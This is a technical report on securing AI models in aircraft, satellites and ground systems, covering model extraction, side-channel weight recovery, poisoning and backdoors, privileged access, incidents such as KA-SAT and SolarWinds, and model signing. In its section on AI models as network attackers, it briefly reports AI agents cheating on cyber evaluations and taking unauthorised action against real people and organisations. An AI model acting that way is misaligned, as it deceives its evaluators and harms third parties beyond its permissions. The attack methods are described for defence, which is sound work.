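The best copy took five queries per unknown value. At that rate, copying an image model with 5 million weights would take 25 million queries, or about a month at ten per second. This is a rough estimate because the ratio may not hold for larger networks. An attacker could also settle for a less exact copy and start from a public base model.

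The attacker also has to know or guess how the network is built. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) cites later studies that recovered a model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training).

There is much less evidence from aviation and space. Weber and Franke, Thummala and colleagues and, in 2026, Shigol and colleagues all list extraction as a threat, but none of them extracted a model. The query counts above come from small models trained on general-purpose data, so they are more useful for showing how the attack works than for predicting how many queries it would take against a current aircraft or satellite system.

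### Where an attacker could get answers

A maintenance service is the easiest target because customers are supposed to query it. An airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft, each flying five times a day, would submit 1,000 sets of engine readings daily and reach 11,125 queries in less than two weeks of normal use. But real readings tend to resemble one another, so each would reveal less about the model than a random input.

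An attacker who has the hardware can work much faster. They might capture a drone, or buy an avionics box removed for repair or taken from a scrapped aircraft. They could then replace the camera's images with their own and run the device continuously, with no supplier counting the queries. At ten answers per second, 11,125 queries would take about 19 minutes. If the device stores the model's weights without encryption, the attacker can copy them instead of querying the model.

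Querying a model on board a satellite is much harder. An outsider would have to arrange a scene on the ground, wait for the satellite to pass over and obtain the model's output. At one pass a day, 1,000 queries would take nearly three years. Thummala and colleagues point out that a port for remote diagnosis or maintenance could let an attacker query the model directly. An attacker who could also send commands would have little reason to query the model.

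The same model may be easier to reach on the ground, where engineers keep copies for testing. An agency that publishes satellite images with a model's results also gives outsiders matching inputs and outputs, although they cannot choose the inputs.

Weber and Franke consider insiders the most likely to extract a model, in particular staff who can use an AI system but have no access to the mission data behind it. Hackers and states might reach the system by breaking into its network. Weber and Franke include criminals and competitors only where the system is open to the public. Thummala and colleagues note that insiders at the developer could leak the model's details, so they may not need to extract it.

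### Reading weights from a chip

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as a chip's power use, radio emissions or running time. Shigol and colleagues warn that side channels may expose a model's parameters. A layer's running time gives a clue to its size, and a chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it processes.

An attacker can work out a neural network's weights one at a time by measuring the power use of an accelerator, a chip built to run such networks. Suppose each weight is stored as one of 256 values. The attacker feeds the chip known inputs and records its power use as it multiplies them by the first weight, then calculates how the power should have varied for each possible value. The value that best matches the recordings is probably correct, and the attacker moves on to the next weight. Finding two weights this way takes 512 guesses, whereas trying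 every pair would take 65,536.

To extract a model by measuring a chip's activity, the attacker needs the chip itself, measuring equipment close to it and many repeated runs. The method is therefore plausible for a captured drone or a removed avionics box, but not for a satellite in orbit. Accelerators make it harder because they perform many multiplications at once, which mixes the measurements together. Hiding the model's confidence scores does not prevent the attack, because the attacker measures the chip's activity instead of using the final output.

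### Intellectual property and mission history

The most direct loss is commercial. If a supplier charges for each prediction, a customer with a good copy can stop paying.

Extracting a copy of a model can also reduce the number of queries needed to recover its training data. Earlier researchers had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face from a model that recognised 40 people, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a copy of such a model with 41,216 queries, then ran the same attack, known as model inversion, on the copy without querying the original again. A query limit based on the 800,000 needed for direct inversion would therefore be far too high.

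For a space operator, the equivalent of a face might be the pattern of readings before a past failure. Weber and Franke warn that incident records may reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. They also suggest that an attacker could vary an input until the model gives a perfect confidence score, which would indicate a match with a training record. A perfect score is weak evidence by itself, because models can also give one for easy cases that were not in their training data. Thummala and colleagues describe a better method, in which the attacker trains "shadow models" to learn how a model's responses differ between records that were in its training data and records that were not.

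### Adversarial examples that transfer from a copy

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a copy of the target model, which need not be exact. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and colleagues, who extracted substitute networks that agreed with the target on only about 80% of test inputs. Adversarial examples made on the substitutes were still highly likely to fool the target.

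The simple aircraft detector from the section on sensors, with its 10,000 pixel weights of 0.01 or −0.01, helps explain why an attack can work even with an imperfect copy of the model. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the image's total from 2 to below zero by changing each pixel by just over 0.02. If their copy has the wrong sign for a fifth of the pixels, some changes work against the others, but a slightly more visible change of about 0.034 per pixel is still enough.

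Thummala and colleagues also expect attacks to transfer between spacecraft, because developers often train models for standard tasks, such as spotting debris, on similar data. An attacker might then need only a published model for the same task, without making any queries. They argue for this transfer but do not measure it, and differences in cameras or preprocessing could weaken it. They also point to the growing use of shared flight software such as NASA's. Sharing software can spread ordinary software flaws from one spacecraft to another, but it does not mean that two models will misread the same image.

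### How extraction ranks among satellite risks

Shigol and colleagues conclude that attacks on privacy, their term for confidentiality, matter less than attacks on integrity. Poisoning and evasion were among the top five attacks for all five of their systems, while data reconstruction or model extraction was among the top five for three. In those three systems, the average scores for the two kinds of attack are closer than the conclusion suggests.

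| System | Integrity attacks | Privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Beam shaping | 9.03 | 8.73 |
| Anomalies in radio traffic | 8.34 | 8.41 |
| Anomalies in telemetry | 7.23 | 6.36 |

Privacy attacks score slightly higher for the radio-traffic model. The overall ranking is still reasonable, because a stolen copy of a model does not by itself make a satellite malfunction.

However, separate scores can hide the link between the two kinds of attack. In its guidance on Level 1 and 2 machine learning, EASA warns about "oracle" attacks, in which someone sends crafted inputs to a model and studies the outputs. It tells applicants not to treat these only as a loss of intellectual property, because what the attacker learns can help them design more harmful attacks. In their own table of threats, Shigol and colleagues rate extraction as highly relevant to intrusion detection, where an intruder could practise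 on a copy of the detector until they evaded it. A team that ranks extraction low should therefore check whether it has counted the evasion attacks that a copy makes easier.

### Query limits, encryption and tamper resistance

Weber and Franke recommend limiting each user's query rate to what that user legitimately needs. The airline above would need a limit of at least 1,000 queries a day, which is too high to protect a small model. It would protect a large model much better, since the 25 million queries needed to extract it would take 68 years. Several customers could shorten that time by pooling their answers, and the limit offers no protection once an attacker has the hardware.

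They also advise limiting access to people who need it, through the local network or a secure remote connection. This keeps most outsiders away, but the insiders they worry about most may need the system for their work. A query log could help, because an employee who submits thousands of readings that match no real spacecraft would stand out.

If the stored weights are encrypted, someone who removes a memory chip can't read them directly. But the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key must be somewhere inside it. Tamper-resistant hardware keeps the key in a protected chip, which may erase it if someone opens the case. An attacker can still query the device without opening the case, and may be able to measure its power use or emissions from outside. Giving each aircraft its own key limits the damage from a leaked key, but the aircraft in a fleet usually all carry the same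 model, so an attacker needs to defeat only one device to get it.

EASA acknowledges that no protection for machine learning has proved effective in every case, and that the security of machine learning may weaken faster than that of conventional aviation technology. It wants designers to make systems that fail safely even under unforeseen attacks. For equipment that an attacker may obtain, designers should assume that someone will eventually have a copy of the model, and should not make safety depend on keeping it secret.

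### Whether to hide confidence scores

Weber and Franke want AI systems to give only a classification or recommendation, without a confidence score. They rely on Tramèr and colleagues' finding that attackers needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy a model when it didn't return scores. The increase was smaller for some models. Small neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries to copy without scores, 20 times the 5,410 needed with them, and the copies made without scores matched the originals slightly less closely.

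If the engine model returns only "inspect" or "do not inspect", the attacker needs extra queries to find where the answer changes, which is where the probability crosses 0.5. They keep x₂ at 0 and repeatedly halve the range of x₁ until they find the change at x₁ = 0.5. They then keep x₁ at 0 and find the change in the same way at x₂ of about −0.33. These two points determine the line between the two answers, and finding them takes a little over 20 queries instead of three. The copy now makes the same recommendations, but the attacker still does not know the probabilities, because weights of 4 and −6 with a bias of −2 would produce the same line.

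Hiding scores therefore delays copying enough to be useful for an online service, but it is nearly worthless for hardware that an attacker already has. At 1,000 queries a day, copying one of the small networks would take 108 days instead of about five. On a captured device that gives ten answers per second, it would take three hours instead of nine minutes.

Withholding confidence scores to hinder extraction also reduces safety. EASA expects developers to monitor whether a system's confidence in its output is at the expected level, and to give users training and procedures for acting on the result. A pilot who sees that a runway detector reports low confidence can abandon the approach, but "runway detected" alone gives no such warning. EASA also suggests that an explanation might include the weight given to each factor in a decision. For a logistic model, that could reveal the model's weights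 directly to an attacker.

Rounding the scores, rather than withholding them, is a weak defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but the attacks still worked far better than attacks without access to scores. In the engine example, probabilities rounded to two places (0.27, 0.73 and 0.02) would give weights of 1.99 and −2.90, close to the true values of 2 and −3.

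Broad bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" would still tell users when to be careful, but would force an attacker to search for the boundaries, much as they must when there are no scores. An attacker who knew the cut-off values could still work out the probabilities. A supplier could show these bands to remote customers and reserve exact scores for crews, controllers and the engineers who monitor the model. The supplier would still need to log those engineers' queries, because Weber and Franke consider such insiders the most likely to copy the model.

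## Ground systems, network segmentation and privileged access

Someone who can log in to the computer that stores a model can copy the model without querying it. Ground computers also hold the training data and can send commands and updates, so an intruder who gains access to them may not need any AI-specific attack.

### What the ground systems hold

Operators at a spacecraft's control centre prepare commands and send them through a ground station. Some rent time on cloud ground stations, booking passes on another company's antennas and collecting the data through an online account. Someone with a stolen login could alter images in that account before the team training the AI model downloads them. Taking control of the spacecraft would be harder if it accepted only commands made with a secret key, but the control centre usually holds that key.

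An airline's maintenance systems hold the engine readings that a predictive model analyses and the mechanics' findings that it later learns from. A training cluster, a group of linked computers that train a model together, holds copies of the data and many versions of the model's weights. Clusters tend to be hard to secure because they have many users who run experiments and install outside software.

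Attackers can use the same tools against ground systems that criminals use against banks and hospitals, and they can attack at any time instead of waiting for a satellite to pass overhead. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025), aviation's operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) is becoming more vulnerable as companies connect it to the internet and cloud services.

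Suppliers need remote access to maintain their products, which creates more entry points. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) describes an assessment of screening equipment at airports, ports and borders that identified 13 risk scenarios. Access during installation or maintenance, including remote access, was among the most serious.

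The ground is also easier to defend than a spacecraft, because engineers can disconnect a suspect server, examine its disk and reinstall its software.

### What one stolen account can do

Suppose a satellite company trains a ship detector with 5 million weights. One administrator account controls the training images, the cluster and the system that releases new models. An attacker steals the administrator's login.

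To poison the data, the attacker changes "ship" to "no ship" in the label file for a few hundred images that contain a trigger. If the account can also edit the stored hashes, the attacker updates them to match. The attacker needs some knowledge of machine learning, since a badly chosen trigger may not work.

By the earlier rough estimate, extracting a model with about five million weights would take 25 million queries. An attacker who can copy the model file needs no queries. If each weight occupies four bytes, the file is about 20 megabytes, and a connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer it in under two seconds.

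The attacker can also mark a changed model as "approved" in the release system. If that system automatically signs any model marked this way, the changed model gets a genuine signature, and the people who install it have no reason to doubt it.

### The KA-SAT attack

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband internet in Europe. The American company Viasat bought it in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the previous owner, Eutelsat, was still running the ground network a year later. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of KA-SAT customers' modems.

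According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, the attacker entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff connect to a private network over the internet. This gave the attacker access to the network's management segment, which Viasat calls "trusted". The attacker then moved to the segment that operators use to run the network and sent commands to a large number of home modems at once.

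These were legitimate management commands that the network was built to carry. They overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, and the modems could no longer join the network.

Staff first saw a different attack, a flood of malicious traffic that began to show at 03:02 UTC. It came from modems in Ukraine and made it hard for other modems to stay online. As staff forced those modems off the network, other modems began sending the traffic. Then, from about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes. Staff had little more than an hour between the first visible sign and the mass loss, and they spent much of it dealing with the flood. Viasat does not say when the attacker first got in, or whether the flood was meant as a distraction.

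The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Viasat gives no exact total. It shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems, but this leaves out affected customers whose modems recovered through over-the-air updates. A factory reset could restore the other modems, but Viasat found it quicker to send new ones.

Aerospace America reports that a Johns Hopkins University study based on open sources and researcher Ruben Santamarta's examination of an attacked modem, two other investigations, also concluded that the attacker entered through the VPN appliance. Their agreement may add little evidence, since the open sources included Viasat's overview and a modem would not normally show how someone entered the management network.

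BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* reports that the security company SentinelOne later analysed AcidRain, a program that erases modems and routers, and that Viasat confirmed it was consistent with the attack. This fits Viasat's account if the attacker used management commands to install and run the program. The article also reports that the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States attributed the attack to Russia.

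The KA-SAT attack did not target AI, but it is relevant because an operator could use the same kind of management network to load models onto spacecraft or to erase them. Viasat found no evidence that the attacker had touched the satellite itself, altered modem software or used the normal update process, so checking signatures on updates would probably not have stopped the attack.

The commands did the attack's lasting damage. Shigol and colleagues cite the attack as an example of denial of service, in which an attacker overwhelms a network or its equipment, but that describes the flood, not the commands. A team that planned only for floods might buy more network capacity and leave the management segment unchanged.

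### The Collins Aerospace disruption

In September 2025, ransomware disrupted MUSE, Collins Aerospace software that lets airlines share check-in desks, gates and baggage systems. Ransomware encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025) names Berlin, Brussels and London Heathrow as the airports most affected.

RTX, Collins's parent company, told American regulators in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it became aware of the incident on 19 September. Customers switched to backup or manual processes, with some delays and cancellations. Five days later, British police announced an arrest, and Berlin airport was still struggling to restore its systems, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

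This incident shows how far a fault in one supplier's product can spread, although it was not an attack on AI either, and none of these accounts describes any danger to aircraft in flight. RTX said that the MUSE systems were on each customer's own network, outside RTX's corporate network, yet several airports lost the service together. RTX did not explain how the ransomware reached the systems, so it is unclear whether better separation would have helped. An attacker who compromised a maintenance model that many airlines used could cause a similarly wide failure, though it might be much harder to notice than a check-in outage.

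RTX did not expect a material effect on its finances, but passengers, airports and airlines had to cope with the disruption. The consequence ratings in a threat model should therefore include harm to people outside the company that owns the system.

The European Commission puts the number of reported cyber incidents in aviation worldwide in 2025 at about 9,200, including data leaks, ransomware and attacks on suppliers. The total does not show how many reached systems that pilots, controllers or mechanics rely on.

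### Segmentation by data flow

Network segmentation means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Teams can plan it from the data flow diagram in their threat model. They group systems that need similar protection, list the data that must pass between groups, and block all other traffic between them.

The company with the ship detector might use four networks: training, signing (where staff approve and sign models), operations (which controls the satellite) and public (its website and customer portal). It needs only four of the 12 possible one-way connections between them.

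| Connection | What needs to cross | Harmful data that could still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to training | Images and telemetry | False readings |
| Training to signing | A new model and its test results | A backdoor that the tests miss |
| Signing to operations | The approved model | Anything the reviewers overlooked |
| Operations to public | Images and detections for customers | Examples that help someone copy the model |

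With the other eight connections blocked, someone who breaks into the website cannot directly reach the training data, and a researcher on the cluster cannot send commands to the satellite. But segmentation only controls where data goes and does not verify it, so a poisoned model can still move from training through signing to operations by the approved route.

Engineers can physically restrict some connections to one direction. A data diode is an optical link with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. Placed between the operations network and the training cluster, it would let telemetry out, but an intruder on the cluster could not use the link to reach operations. The receiver cannot request missing data, so the sender has to transmit data more than once to guard against loss. If one packet in 1,000 goes missing at random, sending everything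 twice reduces the loss to about one in a million.

Operators send commands and receive telemetry over the link between the control centre and the ground station, so a one-way data diode would not work there. Two-way links like this need a gateway that checks each message's sender and type. The gateway could also limit the rate of commands. If KA-SAT's network had allowed management commands to reach no more than 100 modems an hour, disabling 30,000 would have taken 12.5 days. An attacker who could change the gateway's settings could remove the limit, so those settings need separate protection.

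Viasat's account suggests that some of the divisions within KA-SAT's network worked. The damage stayed within one consumer section, and the government and mobile customers, whom Viasat served directly, kept their service. The division between remote access and management failed because the misconfigured appliance left it open.

In the cloud, the divisions between networks are usually software rules instead of separate cables, and one mistaken rule can remove them. An intruder can also bypass them through shared services. If all four of the company's networks use the same login directory, an intruder who controls it can create an account on any of them.

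### Networks on an aircraft

Designers commonly divide an airliner's networks into three parts. Aircraft control covers flight controls and navigation, airline information covers maintenance records and the crew's electronic documents, and the passenger network covers entertainment and Wi-Fi. Most data flows outwards from aircraft control. For example, the navigation system supplies the position for the map on passengers' screens, but the screens don't need to send anything back.

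Engine readings also flow outwards, through the airline information network to the maintenance model on the ground. The model's recommendations return through a mechanic, who reads them and decides what to do, so barriers between networks cannot catch a wrong one.

Software updates have to travel inwards, so they need an exception to the rule that data may only flow outwards. A manufacturer can restrict that exception by allowing updates only on the ground, after a technician has operated a physical switch. An AI assistant that updates a flight plan directly would need another exception during flight. If the assistant only suggests changes and a pilot enters them, the inward connection can stay closed.

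### Controls on privileged access

Privileged access is the ability to change systems, approve releases or send commands. Network segmentation offers little protection against someone who already has that access on the target network.

Two cases can test the controls. In one, a cluster engineer takes a bribe to poison the ship detector. In the other, the engineer is honest, but malware on their laptop has stolen the session that keeps them logged in.

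| Control | Bribed engineer | Stolen session |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits the damage to systems the engineer works on | Limits the attacker to the same systems |
| Phishing-resistant login | No effect | No effect, because the login is already over |
| Time-limited rights | Weak, since the engineer can request them | Useful unless the attacker waits or requests them |
| Two-person approval | Strong unless a colleague colludes or is careless | Strong if the approver uses another account and device |
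| Session records | Deter the engineer and provide evidence | Can reveal odd behaviour, but point to the wrong person |

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its user's job requires. The company could replace its all-powerful administrator account with separate accounts for data, the cluster and releases, held by different people. An attacker who stole one account could then poison the data or approve a release, but not both.

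Phishing means tricking someone into entering their login details on a fake website. A six-digit code from a phone does not prevent it, because the fake site can pass the code to the real one within seconds. A security key prevents it by signing a challenge from the website with a secret that never leaves the key, which is a small device. The signed message includes the address the browser is visiting, so the real site rejects a message made for the fake address.

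After a user logs in with a security key, the website gives the browser a token so that the user doesn't have to use the key for every click. Malware can copy the token for use on another device. Some systems prevent this by tying the token to one device, but malware on that device can still act through the open session. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the security key again before anyone exports model weights or changes labels.

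With time-limited rights, an engineer has ordinary access by default and requests more when a task needs it. An engineer who needs administrator rights for two hours a week holds them about 1% of the time. An attacker who hijacks the session at a random moment will probably get only ordinary access, but one who can stay on the laptop unnoticed can wait for the next maintenance task and use the administrator rights then.

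Two-person approval gives the best protection in both cases, provided that nobody can approve their own request, including by creating a second account or changing the approval rule. The approver also needs to see exactly what will change. An approver who sees only "Update training labels" has little reason to question the request, even if it changes 300 images from "ship" to "no ship".

Operators may not have time to get a second person's approval if a satellite develops a fault during a ten-minute pass. They can prepare and approve emergency commands in advance, such as one that puts the satellite into safe mode. They may also keep an emergency account that doesn't require a second person's approval, but its use should alert several people at once, because it would otherwise be the most useful account for an attacker to steal.

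Session records list what each user did and when. They are useful only if the company stores them where its administrators cannot edit them and someone reads them. If an attacker steals an engineer's session, the records might show that engineer's account downloading model weights at 3 a.m., when the engineer was asleep.

### AI models as network attackers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with four subnets and about 20 computers. Completing it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

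In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed this range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI had tested.

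Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and three successes with a rate from about 7% to 65%. Either model would still be useful to a patient attacker, because at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. This is true on AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. It is unlikely to be true in a well-defended network, where defenders might cut off an intruder after the first failed attempt. The model also starts with access to the network, which the KA-SAT attacker had to gain through the VPN appliance. However, a real control centre might contain old equipment that is easier to attack than anything on the ranges.

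AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model that finished a cyber range may not have carried out every step as the designers intended.

Researchers have started to build cyber ranges that include defenders. One scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) simulates a company network with seven segments and gives the defender 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. The network's planted weaknesses include default passwords on network appliances and passwords reused across services. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its own ranges, but none of the posts listed on its blog up to late October 2026 gave results from them.

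AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a more realistic test, run on a staging copy of AISI's own cloud platform with the same defences as the live system but no real data. Staff gave several models an ordinary researcher's access and asked them to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model combined five steps to reach other users' work and data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers said that routine review would have been unlikely to find this path.

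A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the models' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials. The test does not show whether a model could have succeeded if security staff had responded to those alerts. Even so, it suggests that an ordinary account on a shared research platform can be enough to reach other people's data, which is a serious concern for any team with a shared training cluster.

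AI has also made attacks cheaper. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models get further on the cyber ranges when they use more computing. Each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of a limit so far. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. Criminal groups could afford many such runs, even if they lack a state agency's expert staff.

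Companies that sell access to their models can monitor and block users, but they can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest one it tested, GLM-5.2, stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones. AISI cautions that the gap may not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview, whose improvement was unusually large.

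On 26 May 2026, the airport association ACI Europe published its *Open Letter on the Emergence of “Mythos”-Class AI Cyber Capabilities*, which warns of AI systems that can find and combine weaknesses at unprecedented speed and asks airports' technology suppliers to prepare for them. The letter calls for stronger identity checks, segmentation, faster repair of software flaws, and "zero trust", the principle that a connection should get no extra rights just because it comes from inside the network.

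The letter cites no attack in which AI was used against an airport. The European Commission says attackers' use of AI has become increasingly apparent, but it gives no examples either. The case for ACI Europe's measures does not depend on such examples, because the 2022 attack on KA-SAT had already shown what an intruder could do after crossing one badly configured boundary. AI makes delaying them more dangerous, because a weakness that few people had the time or skill to exploit may now take very little effort to find.

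Companies may also give AI agents privileged access, for example to repair a cluster overnight. In one cyber evaluation, which AISI says covered seven models and 122 runs, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An operator should therefore treat an agent as a possible insider threat. The agent should have its own account with narrow rights, and a person should approve any change it proposes to training data, weights or commands.

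## Signed models and the channels that deliver updates

Limits on privileged access reduce the number of people who can change a model, but the people who install it still need to check that they received the version the company approved. Artifact signing lets them do this by attaching a cryptographic signature to the file, which shows which key was used to sign it and whether it has changed since.

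### From a file to a signature

Suppose the company with the ship detector wants to send a new model to its satellite. The model artifact has four files: the weights, the configuration, the preprocessing code and the version record. The company's release program first computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight changes about half of those bits, and the chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10^77.

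The program lists the four file names and their hashes in a manifest, then hashes the manifest and signs that hash. Signing takes a pair of keys. The company keeps the private key secret and installs the matching public key on the satellite before launch. In a simplified form of RSA, a common signature system, the calculations are:

Signing: s = h^d mod n

Checking: accept the signature if s^e mod n = h

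Here h is the manifest's hash, s is the signature and d is the private key. The numbers n and e form the public key, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 gives the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16. The satellite calculates 16^3 mod 33 and gets 4, which matches the hash, so it accepts the signature. Anyone could work out d here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use an n with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows a practical way to factor.

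After checking the signature, the satellite recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest. If an intruder has altered the weights, this comparison fails. If the intruder has also edited the manifest to match, the signature check fails, because they cannot produce a new signature without the private key d.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved these exact bytes. It does not prove that the training data was clean, that the build had not been tampered with or that the model is safe. If someone has stolen the key, the signature does not even prove that the company approved the file.

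*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a signature can reveal only changes made between signing and checking. An insider could tamper with a model after training but before publication, so the group advises developers to sign it once after training and again at publication. It also advises users to check the signature again just before loading the model into memory. On a satellite, this last check would also reveal radiation damage to the stored file.

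Signing can eliminate the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if every user checks the signature with the right public key. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it writes that signing completely eliminates this risk. A distributor can also do harm by supplying an old version whose signature is still valid.

### How SolarWinds signed malicious code

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that monitors and manages computer networks. In 2020, the company sent customers Orion updates that contained malicious code and carried a valid SolarWinds signature.

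Intruders had put a program on the computer that built Orion from its source code. CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, describes the program in its analysis *SUNSPOT*. The program checked every second whether a build was running. When an Orion build began, it replaced one source file with a malicious version, waited for the build to finish and restored the original. Before the swap, it checked the hashes of both versions, probably to avoid causing a build error that developers would investigate.

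SolarWinds then signed the result with its legitimate certificate, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that customers received the signed code through the normal update process, and that an Orion update had already carried the intruders' test code in October 2019.

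CISA dates the compromises from at least March 2020. It ordered federal agencies to disconnect affected products on 13 December, so the malicious updates went unnoticed for about nine months. Faegre Drinker's *Cyberattack on SolarWinds Product Victimizes Public and Private Sector Targets* (2020) reports that SolarWinds told regulators it had notified about 33,000 customers but believed fewer than 18,000 had been affected. The intruders went on to attack only some of the affected customers. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

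CoSAI cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key, which conflicts with CISA's and CrowdStrike's accounts. The difference affects which control a company should choose, because better protection for the key would not have helped against intruders who never needed it.

An attacker could do the same to the ship detector by swapping the label file just before training and restoring it afterwards. If the company hashed the file the day before and the day after, the hashes would match. The training program could instead hash the data as it reads it, but an intruder who controls the training computer could falsify that record too.

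For ordinary software, a stronger defence is to build the product on two separate computers and compare the hashes, so that an intruder would have to compromise both. This check rarely works for training a neural network, because processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences lead to different weights. A company can still use it for later steps that give the same result each time, such as converting the weights to another file format.

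### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code when opened. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function on the computer. An engineer who opens a malicious pickle file to inspect the model runs the attacker's code with the engineer's access rights. On a training cluster, that code could copy other models or steal a login session.

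The engineer should check the signature before opening the file, but this does not help if the signer was careless or compromised. A format such as Safetensors is safer, because it holds only the weights and a short description of how to arrange them. Loading such a file should not run any code unless the loading program has a flaw. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule companies can enforce alongside signatures.

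A ban on pickle files does not cover the scripts that often come with a model, such as those that define its layers. The team has to review these scripts like any other third-party software.

### Models built on other models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that the team that trains a large base model is usually not the team that deploys it. If the ship detector started from a downloaded image model, the publisher's signature would show that nobody had altered the download, but it would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had planted or that the model had learned from poisoned data. Fine-tuning on clean ship images might not remove such a backdoor.

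Each change to the model also creates files that need new signatures. For example, the company might store each weight in one byte instead of four so that the model fits on the satellite's computer. This step, called quantisation, rounds the weights and changes the hash, so the old signature no longer matches. It can also change the model's behaviour, and an attacker could design a backdoor that has no effect until the weights are rounded. The company should therefore repeat its tests on the smaller version.

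CoSAI recommends linking the signatures in a chain. The record for the quantised model would identify the full-size detector, whose record would identify the base model. The chain would not reveal a backdoor in the base model, but if someone later found one, the company could trace every satellite that carried a model derived from that base model.

### Files left outside the signature

A company that signs only the weights leaves the rest of the model artifact open to tampering. Suppose a ship detector's configuration file maps output 0 to "no ship" and output 1 to "ship". An intruder who swaps the two labels reverses every result, and the signature is still valid because the weights are unchanged.

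Preprocessing code causes the same problem. If the new weights were trained on brightness values from 0 to 1 and an intruder restores an older script that supplies 0 to 255, the inputs will be up to 255 times too large. Signing a manifest of all the files prevents both attacks if the satellite also rejects any file the manifest does not list. The manifest would still not cover an image-resizing library installed separately on the satellite, so the company would need to sign that too.

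### Model signing, build attestations and inventories

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for this kind of manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (files that tell a language model how to split text). The signature is a separate file, so developers do not have to change the model's format. For very large models, the signing program can hash files in parallel or divide them into portions.

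To sign with OMS, a company can use either its own long-lived keys or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate after the signer logs in. With Sigstore, the company has no long-lived private key to lose. But an attacker who hijacks an authorised engineer's login could obtain a certificate, so the company would still need the controls on privileged access.

A build attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file. In CoSAI's general form, a named signer vouches that a certain process, applied to certain inputs, produced a particular model. For the ship detector, the statement might name version 12 of the training program as the process and list the hashes of the images, labels and base model as the inputs. Recording the program's version also helps with the risk of a corrupted learning algorithm, which Weber and Franke think could come from hackers, states, competitors,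 insiders or honest mistakes.

The signature on an attestation shows who made the statement, but the statement may be false. CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several systems, such as the build computers and the signing service. In the SolarWinds case, the intruders compromised the build, and the company itself signed the result. An attestation is therefore more convincing if a separate system observes the build and signs the statement.

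A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists everything that went into a product. Software companies commonly write these in SPDX, an international standard that also has extensions for AI models and datasets. An inventory does not block an attack, but if researchers find a flaw in an image library, the operator can use the inventory to find which satellites use that library, which can save days of searching.

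Model signing is recent, and its adoption is uneven. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025, and the OMS format followed in June. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also names Google's Kaggle as an adopter. In September 2025, CoSAI said future releases of the OMS software would support signed build attestations. It is unclear whether that support arrived in 2026, or whether any aircraft or satellite maker uses the format.

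### Attacks that use genuine signatures

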